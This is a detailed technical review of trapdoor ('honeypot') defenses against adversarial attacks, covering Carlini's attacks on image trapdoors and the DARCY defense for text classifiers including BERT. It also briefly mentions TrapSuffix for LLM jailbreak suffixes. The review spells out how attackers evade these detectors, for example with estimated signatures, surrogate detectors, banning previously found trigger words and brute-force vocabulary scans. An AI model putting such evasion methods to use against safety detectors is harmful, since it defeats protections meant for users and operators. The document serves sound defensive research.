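Carlini also describes an attack for someone who has the network but not the signature. The attacker runs an ordinary attack on many images, averages the activations of the results, and uses this average in place of the signature. The defense is designed to draw ordinary attacks toward the trapdoor, and the more reliably it does so, the better their average estimates the signature. Carlini writes that this attack also breaks the baseline defense, but he gives no separate AUC for the attack.

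Carlini also makes a more general argument. If an attacker can find two adversarial versions of each image whose activations are at right angles to each other, and submits one of them at random, he argues that the detector cannot catch more than half of the attacks. Strictly, this requires a similarity threshold above about 0.71, because a signature midway between the two activations would have that similarity to both, and no single signature could match both at a higher threshold.

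### The reply and a stronger attack

Shan and colleagues accepted the result. In the final version of their paper, they describe both attacks, with and without the signature, and write that these "effectively break" the basic defense. They suggest that the detector can compare only a small random sample of the activations, and switch to a new sample at any time, so that the attacker doesn't know which activations to disguise. They also suggest that the defender can plant several trapdoors per class.

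On handwritten digits, the attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic defense, and about 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of the activations. Extra trapdoors made little difference. Against the attacker who had to estimate the signature, combining random sampling with several trapdoors brought the success rate below 40%. Each figure comes from 50 attacks, ten on each of five networks, so it could easily be off by 10 points. At a 40% success rate, an attacker still has good odds of succeeding within a few attempts. Shan and colleagues call the results preliminary.

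Carlini did not analyse the amended defense until the following year, when he worked with Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) on *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They developed his alternating attack into a general method and used it on four detectors, including a trapdoor defense with random sampling. They gave the attacker full access to the network and the detector, and counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the image a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector missed it. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5%, every attack succeeded, compared with 2% of attacks in the original evaluation. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector. At a false positive rate of 50%, which would make the detector useless in practice, the paper gives a success rate of 92% or 93% in its table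 and over 99.9% in its text.

These results are not directly comparable with the 40% on digits because the images and attack differed, but they show that random sampling does not reliably protect the signature. An image whose activations differ from the signature almost everywhere will also differ from it in most random samples.

### Imitating clean images

Carlini's attack can move an image's activations too far from the signature. An AUC of 2% means attacked images nearly always resembled the signature less than clean images did. In the earlier example, where clean images had a similarity of about 0.6, the attack might produce activations of (0, 5) and a similarity of 0. A defender could catch this with a second rule that flags very low similarities, at least until the attacker learned of the rule.

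He, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*, instead search for an attacked image whose activations match those of clean images from the target class. In the example, this means a point near (3, 4), where neither rule would flag the image.

He and colleagues describe this as a black-box attack on the trapdoor defense. The attacker can submit images and learn which ones the detector flags, but does not need to know the trapdoor or its signature. To match activations, the attacker presumably still needs the network itself or a good copy. The attack has a preparation phase and then a search:

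1. The attacker makes ordinary adversarial examples, submits them to the defended system, and keeps those that it flags. Their activations show which regions to avoid.
2. The attacker estimates the average activations of clean images in the target class.
3. The search changes the image so that its activations move toward this average and away from those of the flagged examples.
4. A constraint keeps the activations within the range that clean images of the class cover.

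The third step also produces the label the attacker wants. The network computes its answer from the activations just before the output, so an image whose activations match those of a clean cat image is labeled "cat". The same change fools both the classifier and the detector, so the attacker no longer has to balance one goal against the other.

Matching the activations of clean images is also a more general threat than attacking one signature. If the match is close enough, a detector that reads only these activations cannot flag the attacked images without also flagging clean ones, whatever threshold or random sample it uses. Activations in earlier layers might still reveal the attack. He and colleagues report that their attack got past various configurations and variants of the trapdoor defense. IndisUAT, the trigger search by Peng and colleagues, applies the same approach to text.

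### The weakness that the search prefers

The trapdoor defense depends on the attacker's search reaching the planted weakness and stopping there. The six standard attacks did this at least 94% of the time, but their only objective was to change the label with a small distortion. The attacker chooses the objective, which determines which weakness the search favors. Once Carlini added a penalty for similarity to the trapdoor's signature, the trapdoor was no longer the best solution.

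His attack succeeded within the same distortion limit, so the protected network must have had other weaknesses that were just as easy to exploit. Planting a trapdoor adds a weakness without removing the existing ones. Shan and colleagues hoped that several trapdoors per class would cover more of them and perhaps eliminate some, but the small benefit on digits gives little support for this. A defender would have to make the other weaknesses so rare or so hard to exploit that avoiding the trapdoor was not worth the attacker's effort.

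A trapdoor defense might work better against universal triggers than against attacks on single images, because the same few words must work on almost every text, which leaves fewer alternatives to the planted weakness. But Wallace and colleagues found many equally effective triggers in ordinary classifiers, so an attacker who avoids the planted words may still have many others to use.

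## DARCY: planting trapdoor words in a text classifier

Thai Le and colleagues first described DARCY in *Detecting Universal Trigger's Adversarial Attack with Honeypot* (2020) and published the final version in 2021. Le explains in MultiLingual's *Researchers Present Cybersecurity Model at NLP Conference* that the defenders "make the attacking job very easy" so that attackers fall into the trap.

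The defender chooses a few trapdoor words for each class, plants them in the classifier, and then trains a detector. In the paper's example, the words "queen gambit" protect the positive class of a sentiment classifier. An attacker who wants the classifier to label bad reviews positive should then find "queen gambit" or something close to it.

### Choosing the words

Write *h*(*x*) for the output of the classifier's last layer on text *x*, which is a list of numbers, and *c*ₘ for the average of these outputs over the training texts of class *m*. To protect class *t*, DARCY looks for words *w* with a low value of

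fidelity loss = Σ Σ cos(*h*(*w* + *x*), *c*ₘ)

The first sum runs over the training texts *x* that do not belong to *t*, and the second over the classes *m* other than *t*. The loss is low if putting the word in front of these texts moves them away from every class except *t*.

Suppose the average output for negative reviews is (1, 0), and DARCY is choosing a word to protect the positive class. If a negative review with "table" in front gives (4, 3), its similarity to the negative average is 4/5 = 0.8. If the same review with "queen" in front gives (−3, 4), the similarity is −3/5 = −0.6, so DARCY picks "queen" over "table". With four classes, as in AG News, a word that only moves sports stories toward business has little benefit, because it lowers their similarity to sports but raises their similarity to business.

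Le and colleagues chose this loss because a word like "awful" would make a poor trapdoor for the positive class, since the classifier would have to unlearn the word's usual meaning. The loss therefore favors words that already push texts at least slightly toward the class. DARCY mostly strengthens weaknesses the classifier already has, unlike the trapdoors in image classifiers, which were patterns of random noise.

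Two further conditions limit the distances between the embeddings *e* of the trapdoor words:

- distance(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) ≤ *α* if words *i* and *j* protect the same class
- distance(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) ≥ *β* if they protect different classes

The first condition keeps the words for one class in the same region of the embedding space. Without the second, "superb" could protect the positive class and "excellent" the negative class, and the classifier would have to associate two nearly identical embeddings with opposite classes.

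In practice, Le and colleagues set both limits by counting nearest neighbours, because suitable distances depend on the embeddings. They tried 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 neighbours and recommend at least 3,000. Since 3,000 words is about 16% of the Movie Reviews vocabulary, the words for one class need not be synonyms.

The full search goes as follows:

1. Train the classifier for one pass through the data. After this warm-up, its decision boundary should no longer move much, but it can still learn new associations easily.
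2. Compute the average last-layer output of each class.
3. For class *t*, list the words within *α* of the trapdoor words already chosen for *t*, and remove any that lie within *β* of another class's trapdoor words.
4. Draw 300 of the remaining words at random as candidates.
5. Put each candidate in front of texts from the other classes, average the outputs, and compare this average with the averages of the other classes. Keep the candidate with the lowest total similarity.
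6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every class, and then start again with the first class until each class has *K* words.

The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best candidate at each step and never revises an earlier choice. Le and colleagues describe 300 candidates as around 10% of the vocabulary, but they are less than 2% of it on all four datasets. They may have meant 10% of the 3,000 neighbours.

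The printed algorithm also has an error in step 5. It starts with a best similarity of 0 and replaces the current candidate only if a new one scores no higher. If the candidates score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, none replaces the first, and the choice is effectively random. The released program seems to work correctly. OpenI, a code-sharing platform, hosts a copy with the log of a sample run on Movie Reviews. In that run, DARCY chose "unfunny" and "soulless" for the negative class and "bourne" and "masterful" for the positive class. A random draw from the vocabulary of 16,672 words would be unlikely to include three words that fit their classes as well as "unfunny", "soulless" and "masterful".

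On the Sentiment Treebank, the paper's example trapdoors for the positive class include "hard-to-swallow", "as-nasty" and "overmanipulative", and those for the negative class include "well-made". The fidelity loss should prevent such mismatches. Le and colleagues may have swapped the two columns of their table, or the classifier may have learned little about these rare words in a single pass.

### Planting the words

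DARCY next makes altered copies of texts from the other classes. Writing *S*ₜ for the trapdoor words of class *t*, the copies are

*D*ₜ = { (*S*ₜ + *x*, *t*) : *x* is a training text that does not belong to *t* }

For example, "this movie is such a waste!" is a negative review. DARCY keeps this review in the training data with its negative label and adds a copy, "queen gambit this movie is such a waste!", labeled "positive". The copy differs from the original only in the two added words, so the classifier has to learn that they outweigh the rest of the review.

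The classifier then trains on the original texts and the copies for all classes together, minimizing

L = L(original texts) + *γ* L(copies)

where *γ* sets how much the copies count. A second setting, *ε*, is the share of the other classes' texts that DARCY copies. With 4,000 negative reviews and *ε* = 0.1, it makes 400 copies for the positive class.

Le and colleagues tried values of *ε* from 0.1 to 1 and report that 0.15 or less generally works well, though 0.1 was the only value they tried that low. With *ε* = 1, the detector tended to memorise the trapdoor words instead of learning what they mean, so it might miss similar words. They also tried *γ* at 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The convolutional network and BERT were not sensitive to it, while the recurrent network did better with 0.75 or less.

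A classifier with trapdoors is easy to attack by design. In the sample run on OpenI, its accuracy was 75.0% on clean reviews, but the triggers lowered it to 0% when the target was the negative class and 0.2% when the target was the positive class. Almost every attack that the detector misses would therefore succeed. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a large language model so that an attacker searching for a suffix to bypass its safety training tends to find planted tokens, which still lead to harmless answers.

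Planting trapdoor words can also strengthen a prejudice in the training data. If the data associate the name of a nationality with toxic comments, the fidelity loss might lead the search to select that name to protect the "toxic" class, and training would teach the classifier to label almost any text containing it as toxic. Le and colleagues warn that DARCY may pick socially biased words and advise developers to add constraints against this. The simplest constraint would be a list of words that the search may not use.

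### Recognising their effect

The detector *G* is a small network that reads the last-layer output *h*(*x*) and returns a number between 0 and 1. A single detector covers all the trapdoors, whereas the image defense needed a signature and a threshold for each one. Its training loss, as Le and colleagues print it, is

L = − Σ log *G*(*x*) − Σ log(1 − *G*(*x*′))

where *x* runs over the clean texts and *x*′ over the copies with trapdoor words.

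The paper defines *G*(*x*) as the probability that *x* contains a universal trigger, but this loss trains it to be the probability that *x* is clean. When *G*(*x*) is 0.9, a clean text adds 0.1 to the loss and a copy with trapdoor words adds 2.3. Training therefore pushes *G*(*x*) toward 1 for clean texts and toward 0 for copies with trapdoor words. The error is harmless if the program treats 1 − *G*(*x*) as the probability of a trigger, or swaps the two sums in the loss.

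An attacker targeting the example classifier might start the search with random words such as "gem shoe" and follow the gradient toward the positive class. Because training has made "queen gambit" so effective, the search might end there or at a neighbour such as "king gambit". When the attacker puts this trigger in front of a bad review, the classifier labels the result positive. But the last-layer output resembles that of the copies with "queen gambit", so the detector gives the text a trigger probability of, say, 0.97, and the system rejects it.

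This works only if the last layer contains information beyond the label, because the classifier labels both a genuine positive review and a negative review containing a trigger as positive. The detector has to distinguish the two by differences in how they reached that label.

Filtering for the trapdoor words would be less reliable than using DARCY's detector, because the attack often finds a trigger close to the planted one instead of the planted one itself. In the sample run, DARCY had planted "unfunny, soulless" and "bourne, masterful", but the attack found "soulless accumulate" and "masterful masterful". A filter for the planted phrases would have missed both triggers, while a filter for any one of the words would have caught them but also flagged every sincere review that calls a film "masterful". DARCY's detector had an AUC of 96.5% against "soulless accumulate" and 97.7% against "masterful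 masterful".

The log also lists the detector's training texts in three groups, of 1,229, 614 and 614. This split is consistent with one group of clean texts and one group for each class's trapdoors. If so, the released detector also predicts which class the attacker is targeting, while the one in the paper only decides whether a text contains a trigger.

### Results against the novice attacker

The table shows DARCY's TPR and FPR (%) against the novice. The first four columns of figures come from Le and colleagues, who used one or five trapdoor words per class. The last two come from Peng and colleagues, who reran the test with five before trying their own attack.

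| Dataset | Classifier | TPR, one word | FPR, one word | TPR, five words | FPR, five words | TPR, rerun | FPR, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | RNN | 100.0 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 7.9 |
| MR | CNN | 97.3 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 1.1 | 99.5 | 7.9 |
| MR | BERT | 84.0 | 3.9 | 100.0 | 4.0 | 91.7 | 13.0 |
| SJ | RNN | 99.2 | 0.3 | 96.0 | 1.2 | 94.0 | 9.3 |
| SJ | CNN | 95.9 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 99.8 | 13.7 |
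| SJ | BERT | 100.0 | 6.1 | 100.0 | 6.2 | 85.0 | 26.5 |
| SST | RNN | 99.9 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 94.3 | 29.0 |
| SST | CNN | 96.7 | 0.4 | 99.3 | 2.4 | 100.0 | 7.2 |
| SST | BERT | 83.6 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 89.4 | 1.6 |
| AG | RNN | 99.8 | 5.4 | 99.8 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 41.3 |
| AG | CNN | 99.7 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 11.0 | 100.0 | 8.9 |
| AG | BERT | 78.7 | 0.1 | 95.4 | 0.1 | 91.1 | 27.5 |

In Le and colleagues' own tests, five trapdoor words per class caught at least 95.4% of attacks in every case. The clearest improvement over SelfATK was on the Sentiment Treebank, where the defender's own searches had missed many triggers. This supports the idea of controlling what the attacker finds.

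One trapdoor word was enough for the recurrent and convolutional networks but not for BERT, where DARCY missed between 16% and 21% of attacks on three of the four datasets. As with SelfATK, chance may play a part. The detection rates of 84.0% on Movie Reviews and 83.6% on the Sentiment Treebank are both close to five triggers out of six, so each shortfall may come from a single search that missed the trapdoor.

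False alarms are more of a problem. In the abstract, Le and colleagues put the FPR at less than 2% "in most cases", which is true of 14 of the 24 results. In the main text, they say it is less than 1% on average, but the averages in their table are about 2.3% with one word and 3.1% with five. The highest rate is 11.0%, for the convolutional network on AG News with five words. If a service received a million news texts and 1,000 carried a trigger, this detector would catch all 1,000 and wrongly flag nearly 110,000 others. With BERT on the same dataset, it would catch 954 and wrongly flag about 1,000.

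Some of these false alarms were probably avoidable. With BERT and five words, the detection AUC was 100.0% on the three smaller datasets, so the detector ranked practically every triggered text above every clean one. A stricter threshold should have removed most of the false alarms, including the 6.2% on Subjectivity, without missing attacks. With BERT, SelfATK also had exactly the same FPR as DARCY on all four datasets, which suggests that something the two detectors share, such as the rule for setting the threshold, determines it. For the other two networks, Le and colleagues seem to have computed nearly every AUC at a single threshold, as they did for SelfATK, so those AUCs don't show what another threshold would do.

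Peng and colleagues found a similar TPR but a much higher FPR, which exceeded Le and colleagues' figure in ten of the twelve cases and reached 41.3% with the recurrent network on AG News. The only case below 7% is BERT on the Sentiment Treebank, and that row is identical to one that Le and colleagues report for a different attacker, so it may not be a new measurement. Peng and colleagues had no obvious reason to make DARCY look worse, since they call it the most effective defense against universal triggers and their own attack looks more impressive if DARCY starts out strong. The difference may come from the training settings or the threshold. Either way, a defender should measure the FPR on their own texts before relying on the lower rates.

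### Accuracy on clean text

The next table gives the classifier's F1 score (%) on clean texts. Each cell lists the score without trapdoors, then with one trapdoor word per class, then with five. The score without trapdoors comes from the row for OOD, the entropy-based detector, which leaves the classifier unchanged.

| Dataset | RNN | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 76.5 / 75.9 / 78.0 | 78.9 / 74.6 / 77.3 | 84.7 / 85.0 / 84.2 |
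| SJ | 88.5 / 89.5 / 89.8 | 90.1 / 88.1 / 89.6 | 95.8 / 96.1 / 96.0 |
| SST | 84.4 / 83.5 / 82.6 | 81.1 / 77.4 / 79.3 | 93.5 / 94.2 / 93.9 |
| AG | 91.0 / 89.7 / 89.9 | 89.6 / 88.2 / 88.8 | 93.2 / 93.9 / 93.3 |

Le and colleagues report that DARCY improved F1 by 0.34% on average and attribute this to the extra training data. By these figures, however, F1 fell by an average of about 0.9 points with one trapdoor word and 0.4 with five. Le and colleagues may have used a different baseline. The claim that F1 stays within 1% of its original value also has exceptions. The largest is the convolutional network on Movie Reviews, which lost 4.3 points with one trapdoor word.

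These differences are hard to interpret because results varied between sets of runs. In the experiment with the advanced attacker, who skips the top-ranked words, the unprotected recurrent network scored 79.0 on the Sentiment Treebank instead of 84.4, although the choice of attacker cannot affect accuracy on clean text. A change of 1 or 2 points may therefore be due only to variation between runs.

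The convolutional network's scores were more consistent. It lost accuracy on all four datasets, and lost more with one trapdoor word than with five, possibly because a single word can easily appear in an ordinary review and the classifier would then give it far too much weight. With five trapdoor words, the altered copies contain all of them together, so each one may need less weight.

Accuracy does suffer if the defender adds many more. Peng and colleagues report that 50 trapdoors reduced the convolutional network's accuracy by 34.64%.

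### Greedy and random selection

Le and colleagues also tried choosing a single trapdoor word at random instead of by greedy search. With the recurrent network, the greedy search gave stable results for both strong (*ε* = 1) and weak (*ε* = 0.1) trapdoors. With random words, the classifier sometimes failed to learn and had a low F1 score on clean text, mainly on Movie Reviews and Subjectivity with strong trapdoors.

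This result fits the argument for the fidelity loss. A random word may already indicate the opposite class, and with *ε* = 1 the classifier sees it with the "wrong" label in a copy of every text from the other classes. With *ε* = 0.1, the conflict affects far fewer examples. Le and colleagues used only weak trapdoors when they later compared the two methods again, to keep the test fair. They left AG News out of this experiment because they lacked computing power.

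### Time and computing power

On a machine with one Titan Xp graphics card, the search for five trapdoor words per class took about 14 seconds on Movie Reviews and 96 seconds on AG News, which has twice as many classes and a much larger vocabulary. These times suggest that the program tests each candidate on a sample of texts. On AG News, testing 300 candidates for each of the 20 trapdoor words on all the texts from the other classes would mean classifying over 400 million texts.

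The time grows in proportion to both the number of words per class and the number of classes, so it could become a burden with hundreds of classes. Le and colleagues suggest sharing trapdoors within groups of classes that have similar meanings. The detector could then still reject the text, but it would presumably be less able to identify which class in the group the attacker was targeting.

Unlike a filter, DARCY requires the defender to train a finished classifier further on the altered copies. After training, it adds almost no computation per text, because its detector is a small network that runs on the last-layer output the classifier has already computed. The filter based on GPT-2 has to score the text again for every word it contains.

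### Fake news

Le and colleagues also tested DARCY on the fake-news classifier they had attacked with a three-word trigger. With three trapdoors, DARCY detected "up to 99%" of the attacks on average. The trigger came at the end of each article, but DARCY did not rely on information about its position. The classifier was a convolutional network, in which a trapdoor word can have a similar effect at the beginning or the end of a text.

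The articles were also much longer than the texts in the other four datasets, so readers had more to distract them from the trigger. In Le and colleagues' reader survey, the trigger lowered the average readability score of 100-word articles from 8.2 to 7.5 and that of 500-word articles from 7.4 to 7.0. Articles of 50 words scored slightly higher with the trigger than without it. The Gunning Fog index, a formula that estimates how many years of schooling a text requires, rose by at most one year. A site therefore could not rely on its readers or a readability formula to notice the attack. But Le and colleagues give no false positive rate for the fake-news test, so it is unclear how many genuine articles DARCY would have rejected.

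## DARCY against attackers who expect trapdoors

DARCY catches nearly all of a novice attacker's triggers because a novice uses whatever words the search ranks highest. Le and colleagues also tested DARCY against attackers who distrust those words, train their own detector, or have DARCY's detector. They varied the number of trapdoors in these tests because an attacker who avoids one planted word may still choose another.

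### Skipping the strongest words

The advanced attacker discards the 20 best candidates at each step of the search. The table shows DARCY's TPR and FPR (%) against this attacker, with one and five trapdoor words per class.

| Dataset | Classifier | TPR, one word | FPR, one word | TPR, five words | FPR, five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | RNN | 50.4 | 0.8 | 87.6 | 2.9 |
| MR | CNN | 47 | 0.4 | 85.5 | 3.2 |
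| MR | BERT | 50.7 | 3.9 | 85.3 | 4.0 |
| SJ | RNN | 43.9 | 0.6 | 87.9 | 2.4 |
| SJ | CNN | 46.6 | 4.9 | 92.0 | 4.3 |
| SJ | BERT | 41.0 | 6.1 | 100.0 | 6.2 |
| SST | RNN | 39.6 | 0.2 | 89.4 | 3.2 |
| SST | CNN | 19.6 | 0.9 | 71.5 | 5.4 |
| SST | BERT | 1.6 | 1.6 | 89.4 | 1.6 |
| AG | RNN | 88.4 | 80.4 | 99.8 | 9.3 |
| AG | CNN | 85.5 | 19.0 | 99.9 | 14.7 |
| AG | BERT | 40.7 | 0.1 | 94.0 | 0.1 |

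With one trapdoor word, the average TPR fell from about 95% against the novice to 46%. It fell from 100% to 50.4% for the recurrent network on Movie Reviews, and from 83.6% to 1.6% for BERT on the Sentiment Treebank. The 1.6% equals the FPR, so the detector flagged attacked texts no more often than clean ones.

The 88.4% for the recurrent network on AG News is no better, because that detector also flagged 80.4% of clean texts. Against the novice attacker, the same setup flagged 5.4% of them. The attacker's method can't change which clean texts a detector flags, so the training of at least one detector probably went wrong.

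Detection declined much less with five trapdoor words. The average TPR fell from 99% to 90%, and the AUC stayed above 90% in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was the convolutional network on the Sentiment Treebank, with an AUC of 83.0%.

Le and colleagues do not explain in detail why extra trapdoor words help so much, but the length of the attacker's candidate list may explain it. Suppose each trapdoor word and its six closest neighbours all rank among the top 40 candidates. One trapdoor then takes up seven places, and an attacker who skips 20 candidates can avoid all of them. Five trapdoors take up 35 places, so at least 15 of these words remain after the attacker skips 20.

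These results measure only detection. Le and colleagues do not report how often the advanced attacker's triggers made the classifier mislabel a text, so some of the missed attacks may have been harmless.

### Training a surrogate detector

The adaptive attacker trains a surrogate detector on triggers from earlier searches, then looks for a trigger that fools the classifier and that the surrogate does not detect. Le and colleagues call each earlier search a query and used ten in their main test. The surrogate learns to use the classifier's last-layer output to distinguish texts with these triggers from clean ones, just as the real detector does for texts with the planted words.

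Le and colleagues do not print a formula for the final search. One simple version adds a penalty to the attacker's original loss L(*S*) and minimizes

L(*S*) − *λ* Σ log(1 − *p*′(*S* + *x*))

where *p*′ is the surrogate's probability that the text contains a trigger and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. An oracle attacker can use the same formula with the real detector's probability *p* in place of *p*′.

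In the following invented example, the defender planted "queen" and "rook", but all ten of the attacker's searches ended near "queen", so the surrogate detects "king gambit" but not "rook endgame". The totals are for a single text, with *λ* = 1.

| Trigger | Classifier loss | *p*′ (surrogate) | *p* (real detector) | Total, adaptive | Total, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king gambit | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
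| rook endgame | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 3.20 |
| velvet lamp | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The adaptive attacker picks "rook endgame", which has the lowest total, and the real detector catches it. If the defender had planted only "queen", "rook endgame" would have no special effect on the classifier. The attacker would then pick "velvet lamp", which the detector misses.

The measurements follow this pattern, though Le and colleagues report them only for Movie Reviews and Subjectivity and write that the other datasets gave similar results. With one trapdoor per class, the adaptive attacker lowered the average TPR to nearly zero. With five or more, the TPR rose to about 90% in most cases, and with ten or more it was above 98%.

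Making more than ten queries did not help the attacker, however many trapdoors the classifier contained. With a single trapdoor, the attacker must have already done nearly all the possible damage within ten queries. With several trapdoors, the result suggests that further searches kept finding the same words.

On the convolutional network, greedy selection also kept more trapdoors secret than random selection did, but the two methods' TPRs converged as the number of trapdoors grew. The share of trapdoors the attacker finds may therefore matter less than whether enough remain hidden.

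The TPR may also be high because the attacker's search failed to evade even the surrogate, in which case a better search might have evaded both detectors. Le and colleagues could have checked this by reporting how often the surrogate flagged the final triggers. If it rarely did, the surrogate was a poor copy of the real detector, as they believe, but if it often did, the attack was too weak to test the defense.

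### Combining both methods

The advanced adaptive attacker trains a surrogate and also skips the top candidate words. With five or fewer trapdoors per class, raising the number of skipped words from 1 to 10 lowered the TPR by as much as 20%. Greedily chosen trapdoors resisted this attack much better than random ones, especially when there were three or fewer. Le and colleagues call DARCY "fully robust" with 15 trapdoors.

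They then let the attacker skip up to 30 of the search's 40 candidates. The convolutional network was more vulnerable than the other two, but Le and colleagues write that 30 trapdoors per class "will guarantee a robust defense". The experiment can't support a guarantee, because the attacker still had to choose from a very short list. On Movie Reviews, 40 candidates are about 0.2% of the 19,000-word vocabulary. Thirty trapdoors and their neighbours could easily fill the list, in which case even the lowest-ranked candidates would set off the detector.

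An attacker could instead consider 400 candidates and skip the first 100. This would take more computation, but Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates greatly improved the original attack. The attacker could then choose from more words unrelated to any trapdoor, though each would probably be weaker.

Using 30 trapdoors is also a large change for the defender. Finding them would still be quick, since the reported times for five imply about 84 seconds on Movie Reviews and ten minutes on AG News, but the effect on accuracy is more of a concern. By the paper's definition, each altered copy begins with all of a class's trapdoor words, and 30 of them would outnumber the 21 words of an average film review. Le and colleagues' tables give F1 only for one and five trapdoors, and Peng and colleagues later found that accuracy falls sharply when there are many.

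### An attacker who has the detector

The oracle attacker searches for triggers using the real detector rather than a surrogate that may be inaccurate. Detection fell significantly under this attack, regardless of the number of trapdoors. Increasing the number from one to five made the drop smaller on the convolutional network but did not prevent it. Le and colleagues conclude that access to the detector is "key" to a strong attack on this kind of defense.

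This result also helps to explain why the adaptive attacker failed. If the oracle's triggers still fooled the classifier, as the search requires, then the protected classifier has effective triggers that the detector does not recognise. The adaptive attacker missed them only because the surrogate guided it poorly or the search was too weak. In the example, both attackers could have chosen "velvet lamp", but only the oracle had a reason to prefer it.

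None of the six attackers has only the list of trapdoor words, although the list could leak without the detector, for instance with the training data. An attacker with the list could skip the ten searches and train a surrogate on all the trapdoor words at once. The surrogate should be close to the real detector, and the attack close to the oracle's. Du and colleagues considered this kind of leak for their language-model defense, and claim that the defense still works even when the attacker knows every trap suffix.

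### Attacking through a copy of the classifier

The black-box attacker has the least information and has to search for triggers on a copy of the classifier. Le and colleagues made the copy with a published model-stealing method, which queries the protected classifier and trains the copy on its answers. DARCY can catch the resulting triggers only if the copy has also learned the trapdoors, so that the search ends near them.

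The table shows the detection AUC and the classifier's accuracy under attack (%) for the convolutional network. The paper labels the columns for greedy selection "Adaptive". The label is probably left over from an earlier draft, *Detecting Universal Trigger's Adversarial Attack with Honeypot*, whose abstract says that DARCY "adaptively" searches for trapdoors where the final version says "greedily".

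| Dataset | AUC, greedy | AUC, random | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 74.2 | 85.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| SJ | 87.2 | 76.8 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| SST | 58.8 | 49.8 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| AG | 67.9 | 53.3 | 55.9 | 75.3 |

Le and colleagues conclude that the trapdoors transfer "to some degree" on every dataset except the Sentiment Treebank, and that the outcome depends heavily on the dataset and the model-stealing method. On AG News, the detector performed poorly, but the attack also did less damage. On the Sentiment Treebank, the detector's AUC was close to chance and the triggers still lowered accuracy to about 20%.

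The attacker with the least knowledge therefore did far better than the novice, against whom the same network with five trapdoors had an AUC of at least 94.5% on every dataset. The copy probably imitates the original imperfectly, with weaker trapdoors, so the search is more likely to find other effective triggers.

This is a problem for the white-box results too, because an attacker who has the classifier's weights can ignore them and train a copy instead. The four datasets are public, so an attacker could train a classifier without trapdoors on the same texts and search it for triggers. When Shan and colleagues tried the equivalent on images, few of the attacks transferred to the protected network. But universal triggers often transfer between text classifiers, and Le and colleagues did not test a copy trained without trapdoors.

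### Removing the trapdoors

An attacker who has the weights could also try to remove the trapdoors before searching. Le and colleagues tested pruning, which deletes the parameters with the smallest values. The attacker hopes that the trapdoors depend on these parameters more than ordinary classification does. The table gives the F1 score and the detection AUC (%) for the convolutional network.

| Dataset | F1, 20% pruned | AUC, 20% pruned | F1, 50% pruned | AUC, 50% pruned |
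|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 64.9 | 99.3 | 51.3 | 91.9 |
| SJ | 80.0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 99.4 |
| SST | 37.3 | 68.2 | 66.6 | 50.3 |
| AG | 17.1 | 98.5 | 11.9 | 87.3 |

Deleting half of the parameters lowered F1 by 30.5% on average, while the AUC averaged 93% on the three datasets other than the Sentiment Treebank. Le and colleagues present this as evidence that an attacker can't remove the trapdoors without ruining the classifier.

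Most of the average loss comes from AG News, where the classifier's F1 fell about 77 points from its unpruned score with five trapdoors. It fell only 7 points on Subjectivity and 13 on the Sentiment Treebank. On the Sentiment Treebank, pruning half of the parameters therefore left the detector no better than random guessing, while the classifier still worked fairly well. But the same classifier had a much lower F1 with only 20% of its parameters pruned, which is hard to explain except by chance or an error, so none of these figures is strong evidence.

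The loss of accuracy would not necessarily stop an attacker either. The attacker prunes a private copy, which only has to be good enough to find triggers that transfer to the defender's intact classifier. Le and colleagues do not report whether triggers from the pruned copy fooled the original classifier or escaped its detector.

Le and colleagues also considered tools for finding backdoors, which closely resemble trapdoors. They write that the tools for images work poorly when most classes have trapdoors, as they do under DARCY. They also write that one tool for text needs the training data and another, ONION, does not apply to this task. They did not try T-Miner, which appeared in 2021 and looks for planted weaknesses in text classifiers.

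### Does the search always find the same trapdoors?

Le and colleagues mainly attribute DARCY's robustness to the trigger search converging on a few trapdoors, wherever it starts and however many the classifier contains, so the attacker never learns about most of them. They contrast this with trapdoors in image classifiers, where Carlini could estimate the signature from the results of ordinary attacks. They leave testing this on other models and datasets to future work.

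Even if it does, the argument covers only one search algorithm, restarted from random words. An attacker can ban every word that earlier searches found, along with its close neighbours, and search again. If the first search ends at "queen", the second must end elsewhere, perhaps at "rook". After enough rounds, the attacker could have examples of most of the trapdoors to train the surrogate on.

Skipping the top candidates is a much milder change. It discards a fixed number of words at each step, whether or not they are planted, and keeps no record of what earlier searches found. The search still ranks the remaining words by the same gradient.

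An attacker with the weights may not need a gradient search to find the trapdoors. Testing each of the 19,000 words in the Movie Reviews vocabulary on 100 reviews would take 1.9 million classifications of short texts, which is feasible for a network with 6 million parameters. DARCY's own selection procedure tests words in much the same way. Planted words should stand out because they push reviews so strongly toward one class, unless the classifier has learned to respond only when several of them occur together. The attacker's list would also include some ordinary words with strong sentiment, such as "awful", but training the surrogate on a few extra words would do little harm.

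The averages may also make DARCY look safer than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and scoring a defense by the most successful one on each input, but Le and colleagues averaged over runs. Since every text in a run carries the same trigger, an average TPR of 90% may mean that the detector catches nine in ten triggers almost every time and almost always misses the rest. If so, an attacker who runs ten independent searches has a 65% chance of finding at least one trigger that gets through. The attacker could then identify it by submitting a few texts to the live system.

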